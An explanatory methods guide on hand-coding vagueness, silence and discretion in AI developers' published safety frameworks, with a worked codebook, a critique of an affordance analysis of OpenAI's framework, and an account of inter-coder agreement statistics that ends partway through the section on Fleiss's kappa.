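# Measuring vagueness in small sets of documents by hand coding, with AI developers' safety frameworks as the main case

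## Why a few dozen documents need a different way of measuring vagueness

Content analysis is a family of research methods in which readers examine a set of texts under written rules and record what they find, so that they can count the results and others can repeat the work. Social scientists have long applied it to newspapers, party manifestos and court opinions. Its newer subjects include safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Regulators and researchers read these policies to learn what a developer has promised, but some promises are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the developer has kept them.

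In its December 2025 framework, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, required as a condition of deployment that a system keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts answers it gives elsewhere. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, reproduces the wording and records that xAI has since dropped the number. While the limit was in force, anyone with access to the model could run the benchmark and compare the result with one half, though testers might disagree about the settings.

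Amazon made a different kind of promise. When evaluations show that a model has crossed one of the company's critical capability thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model crosses a threshold and Amazon adds a filter to the model's outputs. Amazon and a critic could disagree about whether this kept the promise, and nothing in the quoted sentence would settle the disagreement.

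### Vagueness, ambiguity, silence and discretion

A vague statement leaves unclear which cases satisfy it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its author kept to it. Amazon's sentence is an example. Readers understand the phrase "appropriate safeguards" but cannot say where appropriate safeguards stop and inadequate ones begin.

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Naver, a South Korean internet company, wrote in its 2024 framework (public in English only as a summary page) that it would assess a system early "when performance is seen to have increased six times". This could mean that performance has grown sixfold or that it has risen on six occasions. Naver almost certainly meant the first, but the words allow both, and each reading is fairly exact on its own. A clarification fixes this kind of problem. Anthropic once tied a reassessment to "six months' worth" of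 finetuning and similar work, which could mean a period or an amount of effort, and added that it meant calendar time. A similar note wouldn't fix Amazon's phrase "appropriate safeguards", because Amazon would first have to decide which safeguards are enough.

Silence is the absence of any statement on a matter. METR found conditions for halting the development of a model in eight of twelve frameworks; the other four, from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, have none. A coder needs to record silence separately from vagueness, since a measure that only counts vague phrases would give a perfect score to a document with no text. A developer could also improve its score by deleting a vague promise to pause.

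Discretionary language lets the author decide later whether to act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions, including pausing development, in most of the frameworks they read. Discretion is easy to confuse with vagueness, and the two often occur together, but either can occur alone. xAI introduced its framework as an outline of the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". A threshold can be exact without binding the developer, if the developer only "may" use it. Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" has the opposite fault, because it says firmly that Amazon "will" act but leaves open what Amazon will do. The word "appropriate" can also create discretion, as in "update as appropriate", which leaves open whether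 anyone will update anything. A coder who treats vagueness and discretion as the same thing will give the same mark to two sentences that need different changes.

### The documents

Anthropic published the first safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more have joined them since. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk-rating organisation, assessed them. They read a little over 100 pages in all and gave a median score of 18%.

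Zhu, writing in September 2026, again counts twelve developers, with 43 framework files between them. If a version is one dated edition of a framework, there are fewer versions than files. Zhu's figures for each developer add up to 31 labelled versions. Most of the remaining files are texts that a developer substituted for an older one without changing the label, so two people can have different texts with the same version number. The table gives the developers' names and risk domains as METR listed them in December 2025, and version counts derived from Zhu's figures. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

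| Developer | Name of the framework | Labelled versions | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | CBRN, autonomous AI research, cyber operations |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 5 | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
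| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2 | Loss of control, misuse |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 1 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 1 | Malicious use, harmful outputs |
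| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 1 | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 1 | Cyberoffense, AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 1 | Cyber offense, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, discrimination at scale |

Any such count depends on deciding what qualifies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, mentions a summary of governance practices from IBM and an on-device safety framework from Samsung but includes neither in its twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a California law. OpenAI (2026) followed in May 2026 with a text of about twenty pages explaining how its practices fit California's and the EU's requirements, though the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.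 Zhu classifies Anthropic's text as a companion document and doesn't include it in the 43.

Some large developers have no published framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which periodically grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), found none at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged Mistral to publish one. The number of versions will still rise, because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

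The twelve differ in nearly everything a researcher would want to hold constant. Zhu traced 17 commitments in Naver's 2024 summary and 73 in Anthropic's first version. Meta covers two risk domains and Google DeepMind five, while Cohere covers malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code, which most of the others leave out. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds and says they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts", so loose wording can be a reasoned choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists differences in how often developers evaluate their models and how far they will go if a risk appears, such as whether they would delete a model or only pause work on it.

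The documents also differ in purpose, which affects what a vague phrase is evidence of. A developer may write for its own staff, the public or a regulator. Zhu notes that Anthropic's compliance document follows the California statute almost word for word on updates, so a vague term there may come from the legislature rather than from Anthropic.

### The legal background

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The penalty can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the meaning of "violation" remains unclear. The state would have a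 case against a company that broke a numerical threshold, but would probably find it much harder to prove that safeguards were not "appropriate".

The law may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that is penalized for breaking its own promises has a reason to word them loosely. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose developers to liability. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to demand.

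In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Zhu's summary, signatories must keep a safety framework, assess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The code also requires risk tiers that "are measurable", which is closer to a rule against vagueness than anything in the passages METR quotes from the California statute.

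Illinois has gone further by requiring outside auditors to examine each year, from 2028, whether large developers comply with their frameworks. The act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those that also take in over $500 million a year. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it probably applies to only a handful of firms for now. So new laws will probably lead to more versions of frameworks, but not many more developers with frameworks.

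### What large samples supply

Researchers in accounting and finance have measured vagueness in corporate disclosure for years, mostly by computer. Every year, thousands of listed American companies file an annual report with the securities regulator under standard headings. A researcher can take the risk factors section of each report, count the words that appear on a fixed list (*may*, *could*, *approximately*) and divide by the section's length. The result is crude for any single company, because the program cannot distinguish an evasive "may" from an honest one, but much of this error averages out across thousands of companies. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the average over *n* filings has a standard error of σ/√*n*, which is about 1.6% of σ for 4,000 filings and 29% for twelve.

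Hundreds of firms in one industry answer the same questions in the same year, so a researcher can subtract the industry average and see whether a firm is vaguer than its peers. Each firm also files every year, so the researcher can compare it with its own past and set aside whatever never changes, such as the habits of its lawyers. These comparisons work even if the score means little in itself. The researcher can report that 2% of a company's words are on the list, against 1% for its competitors, without having to say how bad 2% is. This approach is also used outside finance; Zhu cites work by Amos and colleagues on more than a million privacy policies.

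Almost none of this is available for safety frameworks. The twelve developers share no fixed set of headings and revise on no fixed schedule. METR's *Published company policies* dates three new versions of Anthropic's policy to April and May 2026, while five developers have never issued a second version. A peer average would mix Meta, with its billions of users, and Magic, a small company that builds coding models. Counting versions instead of developers would not solve the shortage. Nine of the 31 versions come from Anthropic, and each reuses much of the one before, so an odd phrase that distorts a word count in one will probably distort it in the next.

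Errors in word-list counts are easy to find. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels as those at which, without mitigation, models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". That "may" describes what a model could do, so it doesn't give Google DeepMind room to evade a commitment. xAI's "may utilize" does leave room, because it describes what xAI itself will do. A word list counts each "may" once, and a search for "may" misses the vagueness in Amazon's promise of appropriate safeguards. In a text with forty commitments, a few such errors can change which developer looks vaguest.

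A small set does have the advantage that one person can read all of it. This set is also the whole population rather than a sample, because the twelve developers are all those that have published a framework, at least on the definition that Stelling and colleagues and Zhu share.

### The vocabulary of content analysis

With so few texts, the way to reduce error is to measure each one better, which for now mostly means having somebody read it closely. Content analysis makes that reading more systematic than ordinary close reading.

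The researcher first chooses a coding unit, the piece of text that receives one code, such as a sentence, a commitment or a whole document. This choice determines what the study can detect. For example, a single grade for Amazon's entire framework would not single out the sentence about appropriate safeguards. Zhu uses the commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from *must* to *may*.

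The codebook contains the definitions, decision rules and examples that a reader uses to choose a code. Many of the rules cover small details that matter when someone has to apply them. In Zhu's codebook, for instance, a list after "including" sets the scope of a commitment, so dropping an item counts as a material change, whereas a list after "for example" only illustrates the commitment.

A coder is a person who applies the codebook to the texts. In Zhu's study, however, language models did much of the coding and checking, and no human apart from Zhu coded anything independently.

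How far to trust the result then depends on its reliability and validity. The coding is reliable if another coder, working alone with the same codebook, would assign the same codes. If not, the figures describe the coder at least as much as the texts. The coding is valid if the codes capture vagueness rather than something that resembles it. A study can be reliable without being valid. Two people who count the word "may" in Google DeepMind's framework will agree, but both will have counted the harmless one. Zhu treats agreement between language models only as evidence that the procedure is consistent, which leaves open whether the codes are right.

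A simple first test of a vagueness code's validity is to have a coder apply it to commitments whose status is already fairly plain. The code should put xAI's limit on MASK and Amazon's commitment to appropriate safeguards in different categories, based on what an outsider could verify rather than on the companies' wording.

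## Designing a coding scheme for vague commitments

Most commitments are vaguer than xAI's limit on MASK but more specific than Amazon's promise of appropriate safeguards, and a researcher has to decide in advance how coders should treat them. The researcher usually starts by choosing the coding unit, then splits vagueness into questions that a coder can answer one at a time, writes decision rules, tries the scheme on a few texts, revises it, and has every text coded from scratch.

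### Choosing the coding unit

Sentences are the easiest unit to code, because software can mark them and coders don't have to argue about where each one ends. But a commitment can run over several sentences or share one with another commitment. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review of whether it had followed the policy. The promise takes up two sentences, and only the second limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A coder who grades each sentence separately would code the promise without its limit. In a February 2025 press release, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised both internal governance audits and "annual external reviews" in one sentence, and the word "annual" applies only to the reviews.

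The share of sentences that are vague also depends on how much else a developer writes. A framework with 20 vague sentences out of 100 scores 20%, but it would score 10% if the developer added 100 sentences of background, none of them vague.

Coding each document as a whole is quick but hides most of the differences between documents. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine common elements and found "accountability" in all of them. Amazon and Google DeepMind get the same mark, although Amazon lists the officers who must receive certain reports and Google DeepMind mentions "appropriate government authorities". *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a record in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, also assigns its themes to the whole document. This level of coding is fine for finding documents on a subject and for recording facts about the whole text, such as whether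 it has a change log.

The commitment is the best unit for measuring vagueness, because it is what a developer keeps or breaks. But coders must first agree on where each commitment begins and ends. One person could find five commitments on a page where another finds eight. To keep these disagreements separate from disagreements about vagueness, two people can mark the commitments independently, settle their differences and produce a final numbered list. The coders then judge how vague each commitment on the list is.

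One workable rule is to count a new commitment when the actor or the action changes, and to treat sentences that limit a commitment as part of it. Under this rule, Anthropic's passage contains two commitments, because the company also promises internal reviews "on a more regular cadence". G42's single sentence also contains two.

If a document doesn't make a commitment, there is no text to put on the list. To record these omissions, the researcher writes a second list, of topics such as outside review, notice to governments and pausing development, and checks every document for each topic. This part of the study uses the whole document as its unit.

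### One question for each element

For each commitment, coders record who acts, what they do, what triggers the action, what measurable threshold applies, the deadline, and whether an escape clause applies. The trigger is the event that starts the duty, and the threshold is the cutoff for deciding whether that event has occurred or whether the action is enough. Coders don't grade overall vagueness, because two of them could choose the same grade for different reasons, one because the deadline is missing and the other because of the word "appropriate".

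For the first five questions, an element is *specified* if nearly every realistic case has a clear answer. It is *partly specified* if some cases are clear but informed people could dispute others, and *open* if almost no case is clear. The table illustrates the levels with wording from Anthropic's version 2.2 and the excerpts that METR collected.

| Question | Specified | Partly specified | Open |
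|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The team that runs Amazon's threshold evaluations | Meta's "relevant research and/or product teams" | Meta's "multidisciplinary team of reviewers" |
| What do they do? | Report to three listed officers (Amazon) | Commission a "third-party review" (Anthropic) | Take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" (OpenAI) |
| What triggers it? | The end of a training run (Magic) | "Major updates" that could "meaningfully enhance" capabilities (Amazon) | OpenAI's own view that a deployment "warrants deeper testing" |
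| By what threshold? | 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark (Magic) | "Advanced" software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours (Anthropic) | Risks "sufficiently minimized" (OpenAI) |
| By when? | At least every six months (Microsoft) | "On approximately an annual basis" (Anthropic) | "Periodically" (Anthropic) |

Coders mark an element *silent* when the commitment has no wording on it. They also need the code *not applicable* for cases such as the trigger of a yearly duty, which depends on the calendar and has no other trigger. Without that code, some coders would mark the trigger *silent* and others *specified*.

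The escape question has its own levels. Coders mark *none found* if nothing excuses the developer, *bounded* if facts outside the developer's control limit the excuse, and *open* if the developer's own judgement decides. An example of a bounded clause is a footnote to version 2.2 in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. An example of an open clause is xAI's statement that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat "if we determine it is warranted". Coders also record weak verbs such as "may", "aim to" and "strive to" under this question, so that the first five questions measure vagueness and this one, the sixth, mostly measures discretion.

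A commitment is looser without a deadline but firmer without an escape clause. The sixth question therefore uses the label "none found" instead of "silent", because a researcher who used the same label for both absences might later count them together.

### Four promises about audit and reporting

Four developers have promised to tell outsiders, or their own senior staff, how safety work is going. The wording of these promises shows where such a scheme works and where it needs more rules.

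In a press release, G42 announced under the heading "Independent Audits" that it would undergo "annual external reviews to ensure compliance". Reviews and audits may not be the same; in accounting, a review gives less assurance than an audit. G42's summary page for the framework mentions annual transparency reports but no external audits or reviews. The codebook therefore needs a rule on which text counts, and the sensible rule is to count only the framework itself. The G42 codes below describe the press release, so they would not belong in a dataset of frameworks.

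Anthropic promised in section 7.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it had followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". It said it expected to revise the exact list of these commitments. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a separate section on external review. The codes for version 2.2 therefore show what Anthropic promised in 2025 and may not fit its present policy.

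The only labelled version of Amazon's framework requires the team that runs the threshold evaluations to report any result above a critical capability threshold. METR's excerpt lists the recipients as the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.

In version 3.0 of its framework, again as METR quotes it, Google DeepMind states that if it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". This applies "where it will facilitate the development of safe AI". Google DeepMind (2025) used the same words in February 2025 when it announced an earlier version.

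| Question | G42, press release, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Amazon, only version | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified |
| What do they do? | Partly: "external reviews" | Partly: "third-party review" | Specified: report to listed officers | Open: "information", "appropriate" authorities |
| What triggers it? | Not applicable | Not applicable | Specified: a result above the threshold | Specified: the company's own assessment |
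| By what threshold? | Open: "compliance" | Partly: "main procedural commitments" | Partly: thresholds described in words | Partly: "material risk" |
| By when? | Specified: "annual" | Partly: "approximately" annual | Silent | Silent |
| Escape clause? | None found | None found | None found | Open: "aim to", "where it will facilitate" |

All four get the same code for the actor, because three refer to the company as a whole and Amazon identifies a team. Meta's "relevant" teams are coded as vaguer than a plain "we" because only certain people can satisfy Meta's commitment and a reader can't tell who they are, whereas anyone at the company can satisfy a commitment that "we" make. If a pilot showed that nearly every commitment was specified on this question, the researcher could drop the question or ask instead whether the text identifies a role.

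Anthropic does fairly well, partly because it says plainly that the review will leave something out. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written all its reports on time without asking whether the safeguards they describe worked. The promise is therefore narrow but not vague. A researcher who also cares about how much a developer promises should record the scope in a separate column.

Even "annual" needs a rule, because the word is ambiguous. A company that holds one review in each calendar year could hold the first in January 2025 and the next in December 2026, 23 months later. The codebook can settle this by treating "annual" as once in every twelve months and flagging the word.

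The table also shows why researchers can't simply give silence a number. Suppose a researcher scores *specified* as 0, *partly* as 1 and *open* as 2, and averages the first five questions, leaving out any that don't apply. Anthropic's commitment scores 3/4, or 0.75. Google DeepMind's score depends on how the researcher treats its silence about a deadline. Counting silence as 0 gives 3/5, or 0.6, and Google DeepMind looks less vague than Anthropic. Leaving the deadline question out gives 0.75, a tie. Counting silence as 2 gives 1.0, and Google DeepMind looks vaguer. The wording is the same in all three cases, so it is safer to report the codes question by question, with silences shown separately.

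### A case on which careful coders would differ

Coders could place Google DeepMind's condition, "where it will facilitate the development of safe AI", under either the trigger question or the escape question. One coder might treat it as part of the trigger, because "where" introduces a condition much as "if" does, and the duty doesn't begin until every condition is met. This coder would mark the trigger as open, because nobody can say in advance when sharing information facilitates safe AI, and would list only "aim to" under the escape question.

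Another coder might call the condition an escape clause. It applies only after the company has concluded that a model poses a material risk to public safety, and the company could still withhold that finding on the grounds that disclosure wouldn't help. On this reading, the trigger is specified and the escape is open in two ways. Both coders have read the sentence correctly, and reading it more carefully wouldn't make them agree.

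The codebook can settle this with a rule: *The trigger ends where the text has described the risk or event that calls for action. Any further condition that would let the developer decline to act goes under the escape question. No phrase counts twice.* Under this rule, the condition is an escape clause, as coded in the table. The rule is partly for convenience, and a researcher could defend the opposite one. But without a rule, coders could count different numbers of escape clauses in the same framework.

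The last part of the rule also helps classify Anthropic's statement that it expected to revise the list of procedural commitments. A coder could count this statement as both an unclear threshold and an escape clause, since Anthropic chooses what reviewers look at. It belongs only under the unclear threshold, because Anthropic can change what the review covers but must hold the review whatever the list contains.

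### Surface features and judgements of meaning

Some coding questions are about what is on the page, such as whether a commitment contains a number, a date, a job title or the word "may". Content analysts call these manifest features. Other questions, such as whether anyone could recognise a breach, require coders to judge what the text means. Analysts call this latent content.

Manifest codes are easier to repeat. Two strangers with a short instruction sheet will nearly always agree on whether a sentence contains a number, and a computer can check this too. But the presence of a number is often a poor guide to whether a commitment is vague. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or related tasks. This is only an expectation, so a company with 4% on security has not clearly broken a commitment. In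 the same policy, testing "should ideally be concluded within about a month", where "ideally" and "about" both weaken the time limit. Amazon's list of report recipients contains no number, yet failing to send a report to the Chief Security Officer would plainly break the commitment.

Judged codes are closer to what vagueness means but depend more on the coder. One way to limit this dependence is to have the coder write one line, before choosing a level, describing realistic conduct that would break the commitment. For Amazon's commitment this takes a few seconds. For OpenAI's "appropriate and proportional corrective action", most coders would struggle to write anything except "OpenAI does nothing", which is a good sign that the commitment leaves the action open. The lines also let a researcher see whether two coders who disagreed had imagined different breaches or had weighed the same breach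 differently.

The codebook must specify who should be able to recognise a breach. Amazon's reports are internal, so a member of the public would never know if Amazon failed to produce one. Coders who take the public's position would therefore mark Amazon's clear wording as vague because the reports are secret. Coders should instead imagine an outsider who knows everything the developer has done but knows its promises only from what it has published. A separate question should cover whether real outsiders can find out what the developer did.

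A study can collect both kinds of code with little extra work. The coder records the surface features first and then the judgement, and the researcher rereads every commitment where the two conflict. Lists of vague words, such as the four-category taxonomy in the privacy-policy study discussed later, can also supply the surface features.

### Definitions elsewhere in the document

A phrase that looks vague may have an exact definition twenty pages later. Version 2.2 puts its glossary in Appendix A and its detailed capability thresholds in Appendix C, and some of the most important qualifications are in footnotes. A coder who sees only a numbered list of commitments would miss these. The person who prepares the list should attach the definition of every defined term, and the coder should read each commitment with the definitions substituted for the terms.

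Definitions can themselves be vague, so the coder has to check every definition a commitment relies on. If a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place, Anthropic promised not to train other models with "comparable or greater capabilities". A footnote defines this as 1x or more in "Effective Compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. But an earlier footnote calls the way of tracking Effective Compute "an open research question" and says that Anthropic may replace the measure. The threshold is therefore partly specified at best, although it would look specified to a coder who read only the footnote defining it. The rule should be to code a commitment by the least specific definition it relies on.

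Some definitions exist but are not public. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, treated it as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The list may be exact, but the imagined outsider has only the published text, so the coder notes that the list exists and otherwise ignores it. If the list counted, a developer could earn a good code by mentioning a document the outsider can't read.

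It makes more sense to record a clause that applies to the whole policy once, for the document, than to attach it to each commitment. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO decides what the policy means wherever it is "unintentionally ambiguous". If a coder attached this clause to every commitment, every commitment would have an open escape clause.

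Coders should search the whole document before they mark anything as silent. They should not search other texts unless the framework expressly makes them part of the commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, complains that Google DeepMind says it may engage external parties "as needed" but doesn't explain when or how experts would take part, what role they would have or what information they would receive. A coder who agreed would mark several elements as silent, but only after checking that no appendix explains them.

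### The affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

Few hand-coding studies of safety frameworks publish both the scheme and the wording behind each code. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) does much of this for one document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. It draws on affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of what objects let people do. For example, a football makes a game possible, but only for people who can find it, know how to play and live somewhere that others want to play.

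The scheme has six categories, called mechanisms. A document can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demanding and refusing are the strongest because nobody can work around them, while allowing is neutral. The theory also covers the conditions under which a mechanism works, such as whether people perceive an option and have the standing to use it, but the study's tables cover only the mechanisms.

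The researchers first compared the framework with 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on the academic literature. They then looked at three decision-makers at OpenAI: the leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. For each one, they paired quoted passages with the mechanism they saw in them. The same words can get different codes for different decision-makers. For example, OpenAI says that its leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation. The researchers coded this as *allowing* the leadership to bypass risk evaluations and as *refusing* the group any power to block it. The element scheme would record only one actor for that sentence, so it would miss one of the two codes.

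Coggins and colleagues found that the framework demands evaluation in none of the 24 risk categories. It requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the CEO to deploy more dangerous ones. These findings are the basis for the title's claim that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation.

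That claim depends heavily on how they use "demand". They don't apply the code, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could demand anything, and the code would be identical for all twelve developers. The reasoning also seems inconsistent with their use of "refuse". Both mechanisms are supposed to be impossible to work around, so if a PDF can't demand an evaluation, it is hard to see how it can refuse the advisory group a veto.

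The code "encourages" is also debatable. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", explaining that these levels had played no operational part in its work. The study reads this as encouraging deployment at the medium level. Another careful reader might say that OpenAI merely allows it, and the paper has no written rule for deciding between these readings. It also reports no second coder, so nobody knows how often another reader would choose the same mechanism.

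The paper also doesn't describe how the researchers selected passages. Their tables leave out a sentence that METR quotes, in which OpenAI says it does not deploy models that reach its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The sentence is vague about what is sufficient, but its verb is firm, and it is probably the document's best candidate for a demand. If the researchers had listed every commitment before coding any, they would have had to give this one a code and explain why.

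The analysis is still useful because readers can check it. The tables on the three decision-makers show each code beside its quotation, so a critic can dispute one row without rejecting the rest. Stelling and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale, giving quotations and reasons for each of their 780 percentage scores. The six mechanisms mostly measure how far a text binds people, which is closer to discretion than to vagueness. A researcher could use them in place of the escape question, as long as the codebook defines which wording counts as a demand.

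### Piloting, and who should code

A pilot is a trial run on a few texts to find cases that the rules don't cover. The coders work alone, then compare their codes and trace each disagreement to a slip, a gap in the rules or a real difference in reading. Only a gap calls for a new rule. Coders usually discover the need for a code like "not applicable" for yearly duties during a pilot, because few people think of it beforehand.

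With only twelve developers to study, piloting the coding scheme on their current frameworks uses up scarce material. Coders who have spent an hour arguing over Google DeepMind's condition will later agree on it because they remember the argument. Earlier versions of the frameworks have much the same problem because they share so much wording with the current ones. It is better to practise on related documents outside the twelve, such as Samsung's on-device safety framework or Anthropic's compliance document, and to include some hard passages on purpose.

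After the pilot, the researcher revises the codebook, gives it a version number and stops changing it. The coders code everything from the beginning, including any pilot texts that remain in the study, without looking at their old codes. If the commitments come in random order, a coder who becomes stricter over the weeks won't be stricter with only one developer. If the researcher has to add a rule later, the coders recode every commitment it could affect.

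If possible, coders should not know which company wrote the text. Someone who has read that Anthropic came first in SaferAI's assessment may interpret "approximately" generously, and judge the same word more harshly when it comes from a company with a worse reputation. Working relationships can matter too. G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR, and SaferAI later graded it. This doesn't show that the grade was wrong, but it is a good reason to use coders who have not advised any of the developers.

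Hiding the developer's identity from coders requires replacing more than the company's name. "Responsible Scaling Officer" and "Long-Term Benefit Trust" identify Anthropic to anyone in the field, so someone other than the coders has to replace them with terms like "the designated officer" and "the outside trust". Each substitution could change the meaning a little. The researcher can test whether the blinding worked by asking coders to guess the developer after each commitment. Random guesses among twelve developers would be right about 8% of the time. If coders are right half the time, the researcher should report that the coding was not really blind.

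The people who write a codebook tend to be the worst people to test it, because they have discussed the hard cases for weeks and share understandings they never wrote down. High agreement between them, on Krippendorff's alpha or any other coefficient, may therefore be weak evidence that the written rules are clear. At least one coder should have no part in the drafting and learn the scheme only from the codebook and the practice texts. When that coder asks what a rule means, the drafters should add the answer to the codebook, because a later researcher who wants to repeat the study will have nobody to ask.

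## Measuring agreement between coders

After two coders have independently coded the same numbered list of commitments, the researcher can calculate percent agreement, which is the share of commitments that both coders coded the same way. Researchers should report it because it is easy to understand, but on its own it can make poor coding look good.

### Why percent agreement misleads

An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows how common each code is. If two coders label commitments at random without reading the documents, and each writes "vague" 90% of the time and "specific" 10% of the time, they will both write "vague" on 81% of the commitments and "specific" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Vach and Gerke (2023) use this arithmetic to make the point in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If the two coders instead used each code half the time, they would agree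 on only 50%, and 80% agreement between real coders would be well above chance.

Even coders who read the documents sometimes guess. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, describes two coders who are unsure about a case and each make a subjective choice. If there are only two codes, their choices will often match, but the match isn't evidence that either coder understands the codebook.

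The usual remedy is to estimate how much agreement chance would produce and remove it. Most of the coefficients in use have the same form:

coefficient = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the most it could exceed it by. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. Nobody records which codes were guesses, so *p*ₑ always depends on an assumption about how coders guess, and this assumption differs between coefficients.

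A hypothetical example shows how much the assumption matters. Coders A and B judge 60 commitments, using only two codes to keep the arithmetic short.

| | B: vague | B: specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: vague** | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| **A: specific** | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| **Total** | 45 | 15 | 60 |

They match on 48 commitments out of 60, which is 80%.

### Four coefficients

**Cohen's kappa**, from 1960, is for two coders. Cohen took chance to mean that the coders work independently of each other but keep their own habits. For each code, the researcher multiplies A's share by B's share, then adds the results:

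*p*ₑ = (47/60 × 45/60) + (13/60 × 15/60) = 0.588 + 0.054 = 0.642

kappa = (0.800 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.44

In whole commitments, chance would produce about 38.5 matches. The coders made 48, so they gained 9.5 out of a possible 21.5.

Because kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label, it can be slightly higher when one coder is consistently stricter than when disagreements are evenly split. Most researchers would consider consistent strictness the worse problem. Suppose the coders agree that 24 commitments are vague and 24 are specific, but disagree on another 12. If A codes all 12 as vague and B codes them all as specific, kappa is 0.62. If each coder codes six of the 12 as vague, kappa is 0.60.

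**Fleiss's kappa**, from 1971, allows three or more coders. Gwet (2008) points out in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that, despite its name, it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi. For each commitment, the researcher calculates the share of coder pairs that chose the same code. If *m* coders judge a commitment and *r* of them choose a given code, that share is the sum of *r*(*r* − 1) over all codes, divided by *m*(*m* − 1). If two of three coders choose "vague", one of the three pairs matches, so the share is 1/3. The average share over all commitments is *p*ₐ.

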